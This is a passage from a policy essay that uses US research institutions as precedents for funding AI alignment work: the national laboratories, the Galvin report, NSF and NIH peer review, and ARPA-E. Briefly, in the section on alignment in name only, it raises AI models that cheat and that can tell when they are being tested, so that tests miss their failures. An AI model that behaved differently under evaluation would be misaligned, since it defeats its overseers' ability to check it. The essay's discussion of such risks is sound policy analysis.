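This flexibility did not depend on government ownership, since MIT's Radiation Laboratory also had one site and one director under an OSRD contract. The Army's ownership of Los Alamos mattered more for secrecy and weapons testing, and later for keeping the laboratory open. In AI, the closest parallel is testing models for weapons-related abilities, where a tester who sees a worrying answer may want a weapons designer to check it the same afternoon. Mathematicians working on learning theory have much less need for a secure site.

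### From wartime project to permanent system

Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act in August 1946, and in January 1947 a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), took over the Manhattan Project's sites. It kept the wartime arrangement of government-owned laboratories with outside operators. According to *Reinventing public R&D* (Jaffe and Lerner, 2001), it did so because officials hoped that outside operators would protect the laboratories from political pressure, and because operators could recruit without following civil service rules. Nearly all the money still came from the government, so the operators provided little protection. The AEC's research spending at these laboratories rose from $1.0 billion in 1955 to $3.7 billion in 1964, in 1995 prices.

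The AEC also deliberately duplicated Los Alamos. After the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949, Lawrence and the physicist Edward Teller argued that Los Alamos was working too slowly on the hydrogen bomb. The AEC's scientific advisers opposed a second weapons laboratory, but the commission opened one at Livermore, California, in September 1952, again under the University of California. Los Alamos, not Livermore, developed the first full-scale hydrogen device, which it exploded two months later. Livermore's first two tests, in 1953, fizzled. Its designers later produced a warhead small enough for the Navy's Polaris submarine missile, a size that had seemed unattainable.

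The benefits of having Livermore as a second laboratory included competition and criticism. Outside scientists could not check secret weapon designs, so the only people qualified to review a Los Alamos design were often at Livermore, and vice versa. A government that runs secret AI evaluations in a single laboratory would have no equivalent check.

Sandia, in Albuquerque, began as the division of Los Alamos that engineered the bombs' non-nuclear parts. In 1949 President Truman asked AT&T to run it, and the company did so without a fee for more than forty years.

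Some of the new institutions had no reactors or test ranges. In 1946 the Army Air Forces gave Douglas Aircraft a contract for Project RAND, a group of civilian researchers who would study future air warfare. It was awkward for an aircraft manufacturer to advise the Air Force on what to buy, and in 1948 RAND became an independent nonprofit. Other agencies set up similar centers. By the late 1960s there were more than 70 of these centers, which the government now calls FFRDCs, compared with roughly 40 today. Their independence from the agencies that sponsored them was already a public issue by the time of the 1962 Bell Report, a White House review of research contracting.

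### Laboratories with government staff

Two older laboratories show what a government could do with its own employees. In 1922, Albert Taylor and Leo Young, who would later work at the Naval Research Laboratory in Washington, noticed that a passing ship disturbed a radio signal across the Potomac River. Their superiors did not fund a follow-up. The laboratory opened in 1923 and returned to the idea after a colleague picked up reflections from an aircraft in 1930. By 1939 it had a working radar set on a battleship. Gross and Sampat credit this laboratory, the Army Signal Corps and a private laboratory with much of the early American work on radio detection.

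Government employees therefore had the idea almost two decades before OSRD existed, and they pursued it in peacetime, when no company had a reason to. It still took them 17 years to get a set to sea. The Radiation Laboratory moved much faster, but it was working during a war, with far more money and the cavity magnetron. Its job was also different, because the Navy's researchers kept working on a neglected subject with a small budget, while MIT's expanded that work when money arrived.

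Congress created the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA) in 1915, and civil servants staffed its Langley laboratory in Virginia. The laboratory's main advantage was its wind tunnels, which few manufacturers could have afforded. Small models in ordinary tunnels gave misleading results, so in the early 1920s Langley's engineers built a tunnel that used compressed air to correct the error. In 1931 they opened another that could hold a full-sized aircraft. Langley tested designs for the whole industry and published results that any company could use, including those from its 1928 work on an engine cover that greatly reduced drag. Langley is the strongest precedent for a government laboratory that maintains shared testing tools for AI.

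NACA was nevertheless late on jet engines. In 1923 it published a calculation that a jet flying at 250 miles an hour would burn about four times as much fuel as a propeller engine. This was a good reason to ignore jets until the late 1930s, when fighters became much faster. A German jet flew in August 1939, but NACA set up a special committee on jet propulsion only in March 1941, two months before a British jet flew. The first American jet, which flew in October 1942, came through the Army rather than NACA. The Army obtained the British engine design and contracted General Electric to build it.

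Langley's staff were very good at reducing drag, owned the best equipment for studying it and served manufacturers who wanted to reduce it further. NACA mostly left engine development to the engine companies. This is a better explanation than a lack of able leadership or political access, which is unlikely because Bush himself chaired NACA from 1939 to 1941. Staff at an AI laboratory with excellent tests for today's models could likewise keep refining those tests after a new kind of system has made them less useful.

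### The Galvin report and its successors

By the early 1990s the Cold War was over and the weapons laboratories had stopped designing new warheads. The Energy Department, which had inherited the AEC's laboratories, asked a panel under Robert Galvin of Motorola to consider the future of ten of them. *Alternative Futures for the Department of Energy National Laboratories* (Secretary of Energy Advisory Board, 1995), the result of ten months' study, praised the laboratories' research but condemned how they were managed.

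Each laboratory underwent 200 to 400 oversight reviews a year. Departmental orders to some of the largest laboratories contained about 30,000 separate requirements. At least 12 layers of management separated the assistant secretary for defence programmes from a scientist at the bench. After a contractor's employee had a car accident, officials made everyone who drove on laboratory business take defensive-driving lessons. The panel concluded that a system designed to keep laboratories at arm's length from government had become government-run in practice, and it blamed Congress as much as the department.

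Its other main complaint was that the laboratories were "searching so hard for 'new missions'", including help for industry, while important work remained in weapons, energy, environmental cleanup and basic science. The panel judged the system too large for its assignments and found that politics had prevented cuts. A month later, in *Alternatives for Clearer Missions and Better Management at the National Laboratories* (1995), congressional auditors also found that the laboratories lacked clearly defined missions.

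Galvin's panel wanted to turn most of the laboratories into nonprofit corporations, from which the department would buy results without prescribing methods. The panel's members disagreed about whether to include the weapons laboratories. The American Institute of Physics reported that the department was "not persuaded" that the model was practical in the near term or sustainable in the long term.

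Parts of the panel's evidence were weak. Its examples of waste came largely from laboratory staff, who had an interest in less supervision. Its forecast of a 20 to 50 percent gain in effectiveness rested on the staff's guesses and on analogies with private companies. Its evidence on safety was more substantial. At 13 laboratories, spending on environment, safety and health doubled between 1985 and 1990, while lost workdays and radiation exposure stayed level or rose. This suggests that the extra rules did little to improve safety, although a larger safety staff may also have recorded a larger share of incidents.

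Later reviewers repeatedly found the same problem. The National Academies' *Aligning the Governance Structure of the NNSA Laboratories* (2015) summarises a 2009 study by the Stimson Center, a think tank. The study concluded that the governance of the weapons laboratories was not working and proposed a new independent agency. By then, the laboratories had come under the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a semi-autonomous part of the Energy Department.

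The government also tried changing the operators. After a series of management failures at Los Alamos, it put the contract out to competition, and in December 2005 the University of California won it back with three corporate partners (Su 2005, *UC wins management of Los Alamos lab*). Livermore's contract also went to a new consortium. A National Research Council committee later found that the changes had been stressful and had added some $100 million in costs, according to Lab Manager's *Strained Relations Between NNSA and National Security Laboratories Threatens Quality of Science*. The National Academies record that one Livermore employee of more than thirty years, giving a personal estimate, told the committee that efficiency had fallen by at least half in two decades, and faster after the change. Physics Today's *Nuclear security agency and weapons labs at odds* reports the committee's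 broader finding that past lapses at Los Alamos had made managers there so averse to risk that they favoured computer models over experiments.

A commission that Congress created in 2014 again named excessive oversight as the main problem. In *Energy Lab Commission Appeals for More Trust, Less Oversight*, the watchdog group POGO accepted that red tape might hurt some laboratories but argued that recent history showed others still needed close supervision. Both sides have a point, because the lapses were real, but officials responded to each one by adding rules for everyone and seldom removed them. A new AI laboratory would probably begin with few rules and collect them in the same way, so its speed in the first two years is a poor guide to how fast it will work in the long run.

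### Patents after the 1980s reforms

Jaffe and Lerner tested the pessimistic view of the laboratories against data. From 1980 Congress passed a series of laws to get government inventions into commercial use. It made this technology transfer a duty of every federal laboratory in 1980, extended much of the Bayh-Dole Act to contractor-run laboratories in 1984, and let those laboratories sign cooperative research and development agreements (CRADAs) with companies in 1989. Jaffe and Lerner used data from 1977 to 1997 on 23 federally funded research and development centres (FFRDCs) owned by the Energy Department. They matched the department's patents to laboratories using contract numbers and inventors' addresses, and measured each patent's importance by how often later patents cited it.

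The laboratories' successful patent applications rose from about 200 in 1981 to more than 450 in 1993, although research spending fell in real terms. The laboratories began with far fewer patents per research dollar than universities, but caught up. Average citations to university patents had declined as universities patented more, but citations to laboratory patents held steady or rose slightly. Other signs of commercial activity also increased.

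| Fiscal year | Research spending (1995 dollars) | Inventions disclosed | Licences | Active CRADAs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | $5.6 billion | 1,003 | 43 | None |
| 1990 | $5.4 billion | 1,335 | 88 | 1 |
| 1992 | $5.1 billion | 1,698 | 215 | 250 |
| 1994 | $3.7 billion | 1,588 | 507 | 1,094 |
| 1996 | $3.2 billion | 1,886 | 744 | 1,677 |

Jaffe and Lerner estimated that patenting was about 50 percent higher from 1987 onwards, after allowing for fixed differences among laboratories, though converting their regression coefficient exactly gives a figure closer to two-thirds. They had no comparison group of similar laboratories unaffected by the reforms, so another change in the late 1980s could explain part of the rise. Still, the timing and the contrast with universities would be hard to explain if the reforms had done nothing.

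The evidence comparing laboratories is weaker. University-run laboratories patented more, while laboratories that spread into many technologies patented less and their citations fell. Neither pattern remained statistically significant in the stricter tests. Changes of operator were associated with better-cited patents, but the study covered too few changes to establish a cause.

Two cases help to explain the averages. At Livermore, a special fund that reached $55 million in 1994 paid for almost 200 mostly small projects with companies. Laboratory officials came to see them as a distraction from the main programmes, and after Congress cut the fund in 1995 they dropped most projects that had little to do with Livermore's mission. One large project that continued was a $250 million effort with Intel, Motorola and Advanced Micro Devices to print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, the method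 manufacturers now use for the most advanced chips.

In 1994 the government chose Lockheed to run the Idaho laboratory, partly because of its promises on technology transfer. Lockheed gave up several million dollars of its annual fee in return for a share of licensing income. The number of start-up companies from the laboratory rose from none in 1994 to ten in 1996, but the licences had earned Lockheed only about $130,000 by late 1997. In 1998 the department declined to renew Lockheed's contract, citing worker safety and a cleanup project that the company had failed to carry out at the agreed price. An operator responds to the measures in its contract, so a government that paid an AI laboratory's operator by the number of evaluations completed would get many evaluations, including unnecessary ones.

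### Do laboratories outlive their missions?

All ten laboratories that Galvin's panel studied were still open thirty years later. Some peripheral centers do close. Six of the 23 that Jaffe and Lerner studied over two decades lost their FFRDC status in that time. But the big laboratories employ thousands of people, often in places with few other large employers, and members of Congress defend them. OSRD's short contracts could lapse, whereas a national laboratory stays open until somebody decides to close it, even though its operating contract comes up for renewal.

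It can be hard to tell whether a laboratory has outlived its mission. The Secretary of Energy Advisory Board's panel wrote that national security had fallen from 90 percent of Livermore's work to 40 percent, but in Jaffe and Lerner's data it accounted for 62 percent of the laboratory's research in 1995. The figures may count different things, but a government will struggle to decide when a laboratory's original purpose has ended if it cannot agree on how much of the work serves that purpose.

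A change of mission can also make old knowledge more valuable. The United States stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1992, so the laboratories had to judge whether ageing warheads were safe and reliable without exploding any. The panel's first priority for this work was to attract and keep skilled scientists, engineers and managers. It recommended that Livermore hand over much of its weapons work within about five years, but keep enough design knowledge to review the other laboratories independently while the department developed alternatives.

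Sandia's work on weapon safety is the best argument for such continuity. American bombers carrying hydrogen bombs crashed in Spain in 1966 and in Greenland in 1968. Conventional explosives in some of the bombs went off and scattered plutonium, but there was no nuclear explosion. The Defense Department then required that the chance of an accident causing a nuclear explosion be no more than one in a million. Sandia's engineers studied what happens to a weapon that burns or breaks apart, and found that they could not vouch for the safety of many older designs. For example, heat could char a circuit board so that electricity took an unplanned path.

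The national laboratories developed a safety system for nuclear weapons that isolates the detonators behind a barrier, which opens only to a unique electrical signal. Other essential parts fail early in a fire, so the weapon is disabled before the barrier fails. The first bomb with the full system entered service in 1977. This work required people who knew decades of designs in detail and were paid to look for faults in weapons the military had already accepted. Such a group is unlikely to form under a short contract. Evaluators of AI systems would need similar continuity to recognise a flaw that recurs across several generations of models.

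Sandia had expertise but no authority over the stockpile. In 1974 its managers began pressing the government to refit or retire the older weapons, but the armed services preferred to spend the money on new ones. One weapon that worried Sandia's engineers was a short-range missile carried by bombers that sat fueled and on alert beside runways. Defense Secretary Dick Cheney ordered it off those aircraft in 1990.

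## What do peer-reviewed grants do well and badly?

OSRD and the national laboratories both left the choice of problem largely to an agency. As the war ended, Vannevar Bush proposed a peacetime system that would leave that choice mostly to scientists. *Science The Endless Frontier* (Bush, 1945) recommended a new federal agency to support basic research at universities and medical schools, pay for scholarships and continue some military research. Bush favoured universities partly because they were "least under pressure for immediate, tangible results". He had himself arranged for President Roosevelt to formally request the report, partly to counter a rival plan, according to *The National Science Foundation* (Mazuzan, 1994), a short history by the agency's historian.

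The rival plan came from Harley Kilgore, a Democratic senator from West Virginia, who introduced bills for a federal science agency in 1942, 1943 and 1945. He wanted research to serve social purposes such as helping small businesses, controlling pollution and bringing cheap electricity to the countryside, according to Wilson Quarterly's *Changed Partnership*. Bush sent him a 12-page letter of objections to the 1943 bill. Blevins (2020) reports in *NSF and postwar US science* that in July 1945 Bush had another senator introduce a bill that OSRD staff had drafted, and that Kilgore, who felt "double-crossed", introduced his own new bill the following Monday.

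| Issue | Kilgore | Bush | The law of 1950 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patents | Government owns inventions it paid for | Contractors usually keep them and government has a licence | Agency settles ownership in its contracts |
| Geography | Part of the money spread across the country | Best researchers, wherever they work | Agency must avoid "undue concentration" |
| Subjects | Basic and applied research, including social science | Basic research in medicine and natural science, plus weapons research | Basic research in natural science, with "other sciences" allowed |
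| Control | Agency answers to elected officials | Part-time board, mostly scientists, appoints the director | President appoints the board and the director |

Control was the hardest issue to settle. In 1947 Congress passed a bill close to Bush's plan, and President Truman vetoed it. In his veto message (Truman Library, 1947), he objected that the bill gave control of public money to 24 part-time members who had to meet only once a year and whom he could not hold responsible. They or their executive committee would also choose the director. Most members would work for institutions that could apply for the grants, and Truman wrote that this conflict of interest would cause suspicions of favouritism however honest the members were.

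The National Science Foundation (NSF) was finally created on 10 May 1950, with a director appointed by the president. Truman said that the new law met his objections (Truman Library, 1950). AEI's *To reshape federal science funding lawmakers should look to the past* points out that many people regard Bush as the winner, because the agency supports basic research in universities on the advice of scientists.

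Vannevar Bush feared that politicians would distort the choice of research, and Truman feared that scientists would fund themselves and their friends. Truman's worry is especially relevant to alignment because the field is small, and most people who can judge a proposal would also like to apply for funding.

### From war contracts to grants

While Congress argued, two other agencies took over much of the work that Bush had wanted a single agency to do. The Navy got legal authority for an Office of Naval Research in 1946. A naval officer ran it, and a civilian chief scientist directed the research. It supported a wide range of unclassified basic research, much of it with little bearing on the Navy, and let researchers publish their results. It also asked eminent scientists to judge the projects. The office funded research through contracts, but for a university physicist these worked much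 like grants.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research agency, took over OSRD's role in medicine. OSRD's medical branch had chosen most projects on the advice of outside committees. In 1946 NIH set up its own committees of outside scientists, called study sections, but it paid for the research with grants. *The Endless Frontier* (Stephan, 2015), an economist's account of how Bush's report changed universities, reports that an early NIH grant averaged about $9,000 and lasted a year, and that at least 65 percent of applications succeeded. By 1957 the average grant lasted more than three years. NIH's budget rose from $25 million in 1948 to about $400 million in 1960.

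NSF started later, and Congress gave it $3.5 million for 1952, its first full year, where Bush had proposed $33.5 million for the first year. Its first director, Alan Waterman, had been chief scientist at the Office of Naval Research, and he brought several colleagues and many of the office's methods with him. NSF made 98 awards in its first year of grants. Officials found panel members through people they already knew. A panel could even review and fund a proposal from one of its own members, which was very close to what Truman had warned about.

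Grants spread money more widely than the war contracts had, mainly because NIH was paying for many small projects and had nothing like MIT's radar laboratory to build. Ten universities had received most of OSRD's money, while the top ten institutions received slightly more than a third of NIH's awards in 1948. About 120 universities and colleges received at least one award.

NIH also found that money did not immediately produce good applicants. Its officials travelled constantly to encourage universities to apply, and one later recalled that 200,000 miles a year was not unusual. A 1960 internal history called the lack of qualified researchers "a continuing bottleneck" from the start. NIH therefore paid for fellowships as well as projects. A government that opens a large alignment fund should expect the same shortage, among reviewers as much as applicants.

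### From call to award

NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), a call for proposals on AI safety, illustrates how a modern competition works. NSF published it on 27 February with a first deadline of 26 May. University researchers and some nonprofits could ask for up to $800,000 over three years, or up to $1.5 million over four. Applicants had 15 pages to describe their project and had to explain in plain language what "safe" meant for their system. NSF returned proposals without review if they lacked a required section.

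A programme officer, an NSF scientist who runs the competition, then chose outside experts, usually three to ten per proposal. Applicants could suggest reviewers or name people to avoid. The reviewers judged how much each project would add to knowledge and benefit society. They also applied criteria specific to the programme, such as whether the applicant had a sound plan for testing the safety method. They gave ratings and written comments, either individually or as a panel.

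The programme officer considered this advice but did not have to follow the ranking. The officer recommended an award or a rejection to a division director. NSF hoped the director would decide within six months of the deadline. Financial staff then checked the budget, and only they could commit the money. Researchers who began hiring before the money was committed did so at their own risk, whereas OSRD's letters of intent let contractors start before the paperwork was finished. Rejected applicants received the reviews without the reviewers' names.

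At NIH the scores have more influence. According to AIP, two groups of mostly non-government scientists review each application, and the director of the relevant institute gives final approval. The study section's score becomes a percentile, which ranks the application against others the section recently reviewed. An institute then usually funds applications in percentile order until its money runs out.

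American officials have recently weakened parts of this system. In December 2025 NSF cut the minimum number of reviews for most proposals from three to two, and in some cases only one has to come from outside the agency (McKenzie (2026), in *FYI science policy briefs*). In a memo to staff, NSF blamed a 43-day government shutdown, a backlog of proposals and a much smaller workforce. The Trump administration has also ordered agencies to give political appointees a larger role in approving grants. *Research at Risk*, a critique of these changes by the advocacy group Union of Concerned Scientists, reports that in spring 2026 the administration dismissed the whole National Science Board, the body of outside scientists that Bush and Truman had fought over.

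### Can reviewers pick the best projects?

Clancy's *What does peer review know?* summarises studies of whether review scores predict results. In one of the largest, the economists Danielle Li and Leila Agha examined more than 130,000 grants that NIH awarded between 1980 and 2008. They counted the papers that acknowledged each grant, the citations to those papers, and later patents that built on the research.

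Reviewers might just give good scores to famous scientists, who would have published a lot anyway. To account for this, Li and Agha compared grants that the same study section had reviewed in the same year, and controlled for each scientist's earlier papers, grants, experience and institution. A score one standard deviation worse, or about ten percentile points, was still associated with 15 percent fewer citations, 7 percent fewer papers and 14 percent fewer patents. Without the controls for the scientist's record, the difference in citations was nearly 20 percent, so most of the reviewers' apparent skill came from something other than judging that record.

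Fang, Bowen and Casadevall reached a much less favourable conclusion from the same data in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*. They looked only at the 102,740 grants in the top 20 percent, because NIH now rarely funds anything below that. Within this group, the score explained about 1 percent of the variation in results. If NIH had funded only the better-scoring half, a grant that later ranked in the top half for citations would have had a 58 percent chance of being funded, compared with 50 percent in a lottery. Of the grants with a perfect score, 17 percent produced no citations.

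These findings are compatible. Fang and colleagues' own estimate implies that a grant scored ten points better received roughly 96 more citations on average, which is a lot when the median grant in Li and Agha's sample received 116. But results varied so much that an official could learn very little about any one project from its score. The average advantage is still useful to an agency that funds thousands of projects, but much less useful to a new alignment fund with 60 grants, where one or two unexpected successes could matter more than all the rest.

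Fang and colleagues suggest that reviewers identify the best fifth of applications and that the agency then choose among them by lottery or according to its priorities. New Zealand's Health Research Council already uses a lottery for one type of grant. A lottery would save reviewers' time, which is scarce in a young field. It would also remove some opportunities for favouritism, although reviewers would still decide who entered the draw.

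Both studies measure success mainly by citations, which is a serious limitation for alignment. Reviewers can do well by sharing the tastes of the scientists who later cite the work. In medicine, clinical trials eventually show whether a popular idea helps patients. Alignment researchers have no agreed equivalent, so a panel could predict citations well while funding work that never makes an AI system safer. The studies also cover only funded grants, so they cannot show what the rejected applicants would have achieved.

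### Caution and short grants

Reviewers tend to be cautious about new ideas. For *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016), Kevin Boudreau, Eva Guinan and colleagues randomly assigned 150 short proposals in a leading medical school's grant competition to 142 evaluators, so that a proposal's novelty could not influence who reviewed it. Evaluators gave highly novel proposals lower scores. They also scored proposals close to their own expertise lower, perhaps because they could see more of the faults.

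In a later study of NIH, *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (2017), however, Li found that committee members were biased in favour of work related to their own but were also better at judging its quality. So an agency that excludes everyone with an interest in the outcome loses their expertise along with their bias. This is a hard choice for an alignment fund, since a strict conflict-of-interest rule might leave it with reviewers who have never worked on the subject.

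The best-known study of longer support is *Incentives and Creativity* (2011), by Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso. They followed 73 biologists appointed as investigators by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private charity that funds people for renewable five-year terms, lets them change direction and tolerates early failure. NIH usually funds a specified project for three to five years, and applicants for renewal need results to show. They compared how the investigators' output changed over time with that of NIH-funded scientists who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers, weighting this second group to resemble the first.

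The Hughes investigators produced 39 percent more papers than expected from the comparison group, and 96 percent more papers in the top 1 percent by citations. They also had more failures, publishing 35 percent more papers that were cited less than their own least-cited earlier work. The study can't fully separate the effect of freedom from that of money, because Hughes investigators also had generous budgets. The charity may also have picked scientists whose promise didn't show in their publication records. Even so, greater freedom is a good explanation for the rise in both successes and failures, because choosing better scientists should have reduced the failures.

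The White House now wants more grants of this kind. In *Science*, a report to President Trump, his science adviser Kratsios (2026) criticises panels that choose by consensus and recommends longer grants for exceptional researchers. He also proposes "golden tickets", which would let one reviewer champion a proposal that others dislike, and wants agencies to run controlled experiments on their own methods. Golden tickets would suit a panel with one alignment researcher and nine experts in other subjects, because the specialist could rescue an unfamiliar idea. But the specialist could also use them to keep funding a favourite theory.

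Long-term support has drawbacks in a field without clear measures of success. Senior biologists seriously reviewed the Hughes scientists' work after five years, and they could tell an interesting failure from wasted time. Alignment theorists disagree about which problems are worth solving, so a review panel might renew a fashionable programme or end an important one. Kratsios also cites research showing that when a star biomedical scientist dies unexpectedly, outsiders publish more in that scientist's field, and their papers are more likely to be highly cited. A fund that gives most of its long grants to the founders of a small field could keep such outsiders away.

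### What it costs to attract outsiders

Grants can help companies that have no part in the research. In *Public R&D Investments and Private-Sector Patenting*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin, Li and Bhaven Sampat (2019) measured this by comparing areas of research that got a little more NIH money with areas that got less, for reasons unrelated to their promise. These differences arise because each study section ranks its own applications, while the institutes decide how far down the lists they can pay. An extra $10 million from NIH led to 2.7 more patents by drug and biotechnology companies.

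This is stronger evidence on the effect of money than a comparison of successful and unsuccessful scientists. But it does not show whether the government would have got more from contracts or its own laboratories, which the studies of OSRD also left open. Drug companies also have an obvious reason to use a published discovery about disease, while AI companies may have little reason to adopt a published safety method.

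A government that wants research on a particular subject can also publish a targeted call. Kyle Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, studied how scientists responded to such calls at NIH. He compared the subject of each call with applicants' earlier work to measure how much they would have to change their research. It took a substantial amount of money to get scientists to change subject even slightly. However, the targeted competitions attracted more productive scientists, and Myers concluded that this might more than make up for the extra cost.

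The cost makes sense from a researcher's point of view. A cryptographer who moves to alignment has to learn the subject, find interested students, and publish where former colleagues may not look. A one-year grant pays for little of that. An agency can reduce the cost by writing a call that lets the cryptographer keep using cryptography, for instance to study how a weak checker could verify the claims of a much more capable system. But a call that requires less change also makes it easier for applicants to win the money while continuing their existing research.

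### Alignment in name only

Some alignment researchers think a large public fund would do little good because other researchers would describe their existing projects as alignment work, outnumber the people studying the hard problems and fill the review panels. The panels would then reward whatever the average applicant was doing. Politicians could not correct the mistake because they would rely on the same experts. Without an equivalent of clinical trials, nothing would expose the weak projects. Critics also worry that some grants would mainly make AI more capable.

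One reply is that machine learning is also a huge field with a lot of public money and many weak papers, yet it has advanced very quickly. Its researchers can run a program and see whether it works. The same is true of much empirical alignment work, such as testing whether a monitor catches a model trained to cheat. The critics answer that the most dangerous failures are the ones such tests would miss, for example in a system that can tell it is being tested. If panels prefer projects with quick, measurable results, they will neglect those failures.

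The critics are probably right about the incentives, but their argument also applies to private funders. A charity's staff may understand alignment better than a government panel, but there are few of them, and they may also rely on reputation. Critics have also said that researchers who took government money came to regret it because it distorted their work. This testimony is second-hand and would need to be compared with the experience of researchers funded by charities or AI companies.

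Supporters of open calls argue that insiders cannot know who might help. Alignment includes problems about incentives, proof, hidden information and learning, which economists, mathematicians and cryptographers have studied for decades. The British alignment fund's first call drew far more applicants than its organisers could have found through their own contacts. Many of those applicants may have had little to offer, but an insider who funds only familiar people would never find the ones who could help.

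Reviewers from these other fields can also do part of the job well. A mathematician can check whether a proposed proof is plausible without knowing anything about alignment, but may not be able to judge whether the theorem would help anyone build a safer system. An agency could therefore ask one group to judge technical quality and a second to judge relevance, and fund only proposals that pass both. The second group would be small and would need people who disagree about which approaches are promising.

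### Safe Learning-Enabled Systems

NSF's 2023 competition was an early public test of these arguments. NSF planned to spend $20 million over two years, in partnership with the charities Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. Open Philanthropy, a major private funder of alignment research, recommended a $5 million grant to NSF for the programme. Its staff could observe the review process and read anonymous reviews, but NSF made the decisions. Neither charity's employees could take part in any proposal. These rules protected the competition from donor influence, but they also left the partner with the most experience of funding alignment research without a vote.

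NSF tried to exclude work that was merely relabelled as safety research. Its call for proposals ruled out projects that applied existing machine-learning methods without addressing safety, or that would improve safety only by making a system more accurate. It also ruled out research on defending systems against attackers, which is a large part of current AI evaluation. The call did mention some central alignment problems, including systems "competently achieving unintended objectives" and how to inspect the inner workings of a trained model.

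The first round paid $10.9 million for 11 projects, which NSF described in its announcement. Two were explicitly about generative AI. Harvard researchers would look for mathematical assurance that such systems behave as intended, and a team from UCLA and Illinois would develop ways to check and enforce safety rules on the systems' output. Five were about robots, vehicles, power grids or other autonomous systems. The other four dealt mainly with reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, or with data and environments new to the system.

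These were real safety projects, so the result doesn't support the harshest version of the critics' prediction, but it does show how a programme can drift towards better-established neighbouring fields. The call for proposals probably contributed more to this drift than the reviewers did. NSF named autonomous systems among its examples and required every applicant to define safety precisely, then show how to test for it. An engineer can do this for a car that must not hit anything, but nobody has a comparable definition for a general-purpose chatbot that must act as its users intend. A government that wants research on such systems would have to accept proposals whose first task is to define the safety property.

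The open call also did some of what its supporters hope for by bringing in specialists in control engineering and formal verification (proving mathematically that a system meets its specification). Their methods may eventually be useful for AI agents that operate computers or machinery. Some of that work continues. GrantEngine, a database of funding awards, lists a project under the partnership that runs until July 2027 and tests its methods on small self-driving cars.

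NSF set a demanding standard for the programme. It would succeed if developers could explain, with rigorous evidence, why their systems were safe in unpredictable environments. The number of papers from the 11 projects doesn't measure whether they can do this. A better sign would be a carmaker, power company or AI developer using one of the methods to find a fault and then changing its system.

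## What changes when one programme manager picks the projects?

NSF's programme officers can depart from the reviewers' ranking, but they have little control over a project once the grant begins. At the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), one programme manager sets a technical goal, picks the teams, and can redirect or stop their work. The Eisenhower administration created the agency as ARPA in 1958, after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite. The US Energy Department's version, ARPA-E, received its first money in 2009, and Britain opened the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) in 2023.

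*Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2024) describes how programme managers choose projects at ARPA-E. The agency hires technical experts as managers for three years, and each starts by setting a target. In 2010 the target for one programme was an electric-car battery system that stored more than 200 watt-hours per kilogram and cost no more than $250 per kilowatt-hour, when a typical system cost $800 to $1,200. Applicants could choose the chemistry. They sent short concept papers, and the agency encouraged some applicants to write full proposals. Outside experts scored the proposals, the applicants replied to the criticism, and the manager recommended which projects to fund. The agency's director nearly always agreed. ARPA-E then negotiated milestones with each team and changed many budgets partway through.

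OSRD's committees decided by vote, and some of their members ran institutions that held contracts. An ARPA-E manager works full-time for the government and doesn't need a panel to agree. Because the job is temporary, the manager has little reason to build a record of safe choices, but may leave before the projects finish.

*Funding Breakthrough Research* (Azoulay, Fuchs, Goldstein and Kearney, 2019) argues that the model suits research with a clear mission, on a technology young enough to improve quickly, in a field where good ideas fail to reach the people who could develop them. The argument draws on the history of these agencies, so it is a reasonable guide to where to try the model, but it doesn't prove that the model works there.

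### Did ARPA-E's managers choose well?

ARPA-E collects reviewers' scores but lets its managers ignore them, so Goldstein and Kearney could compare the managers' choices with a selection based on scores alone. They had 1,216 full proposals from 2009 to 2015, with an average of three reviews each. If a manager had funded nine projects in a programme, they assumed a peer-review panel would have chosen the nine proposals with the highest average scores. They called a funded project "promoted" if it fell below that cutoff.

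Of the 165 funded projects that had finished by the end of 2015, 55 percent were promoted. Picking at random would have produced about 69 percent, so managers gave the scores some weight. They favoured proposals that at least one reviewer rated highly, even if another reviewer gave a low score. This is the closest evidence so far on the "golden tickets" that Kratsios wants for grant panels, although an ARPA-E manager could also reject a reviewer's favourite.

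The promoted projects did about as well as the others on publications, patent applications and signs of commercial progress such as private investment, but the estimates are imprecise because there were only 165 projects. The best estimate is that promoted projects were about 5 percentage points less likely to produce a publication, with a margin of error from 20 points less likely to 9 points more likely. Projects with one very low score were 14 points less likely to lead to a patent application. Goldstein and Kearney also could not observe how the high-scoring proposals that managers turned down would have done.

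The results are therefore good evidence that managers used their freedom, but weaker evidence that they used it well. ARPA-E exists to find a few projects that transform energy, and nobody could have identified those within six years. Kearney also works for an investment firm that backs some ARPA-E companies. The National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017) concluded that features such as managers' autonomy can help but do not ensure success.

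### How precise should the goal be?

A manager who writes a very narrow goal may exclude the best ideas. The US Air Force tested this in its programme for small businesses, which had traditionally asked for specific products, such as a conductive coating to replace silver paint on aircraft. From 2018 the programme also held "Open" competitions, in which a company could propose any technology the Air Force might need.

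*Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024) compared companies that narrowly won an award with those that narrowly lost. Evaluators scored each proposal on its technology, team and commercial potential, and the budget determined how many could win. Companies just above and just below the cutoff should have been similar, so later differences between them probably came from the award. The main sample had 2,283 companies that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won an award from the programme.

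| | Open competition | Conventional competition |
|---|---|---|
| First award | About $50,000 for three months | $150,000 for nine months |
| Chance of a later military contract outside the programme | Up 11.4 percentage points | No increase |
| Chance of later venture capital | Up 12 points | No increase |
| Chance of a later patent | Up 8.9 points | No increase |
| Chance of more awards from the same programme | No effect | Higher |

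The Open competitions attracted younger companies, but this does not seem to explain the whole difference. *How to get Better Innovation by Opening up R&D Procurement*, the research team's summary in Microeconomic Insights, reports that a large gap remained among 507 companies that applied to both kinds of competition. Conventional competitions with looser specifications also led to more patenting than tightly specified ones.

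There are two reasons for caution. A later military contract counted as a success even if it was for a different technology than the original award. One of the four researchers also worked for the Air Force, though the method leaves fairly little room for bias.

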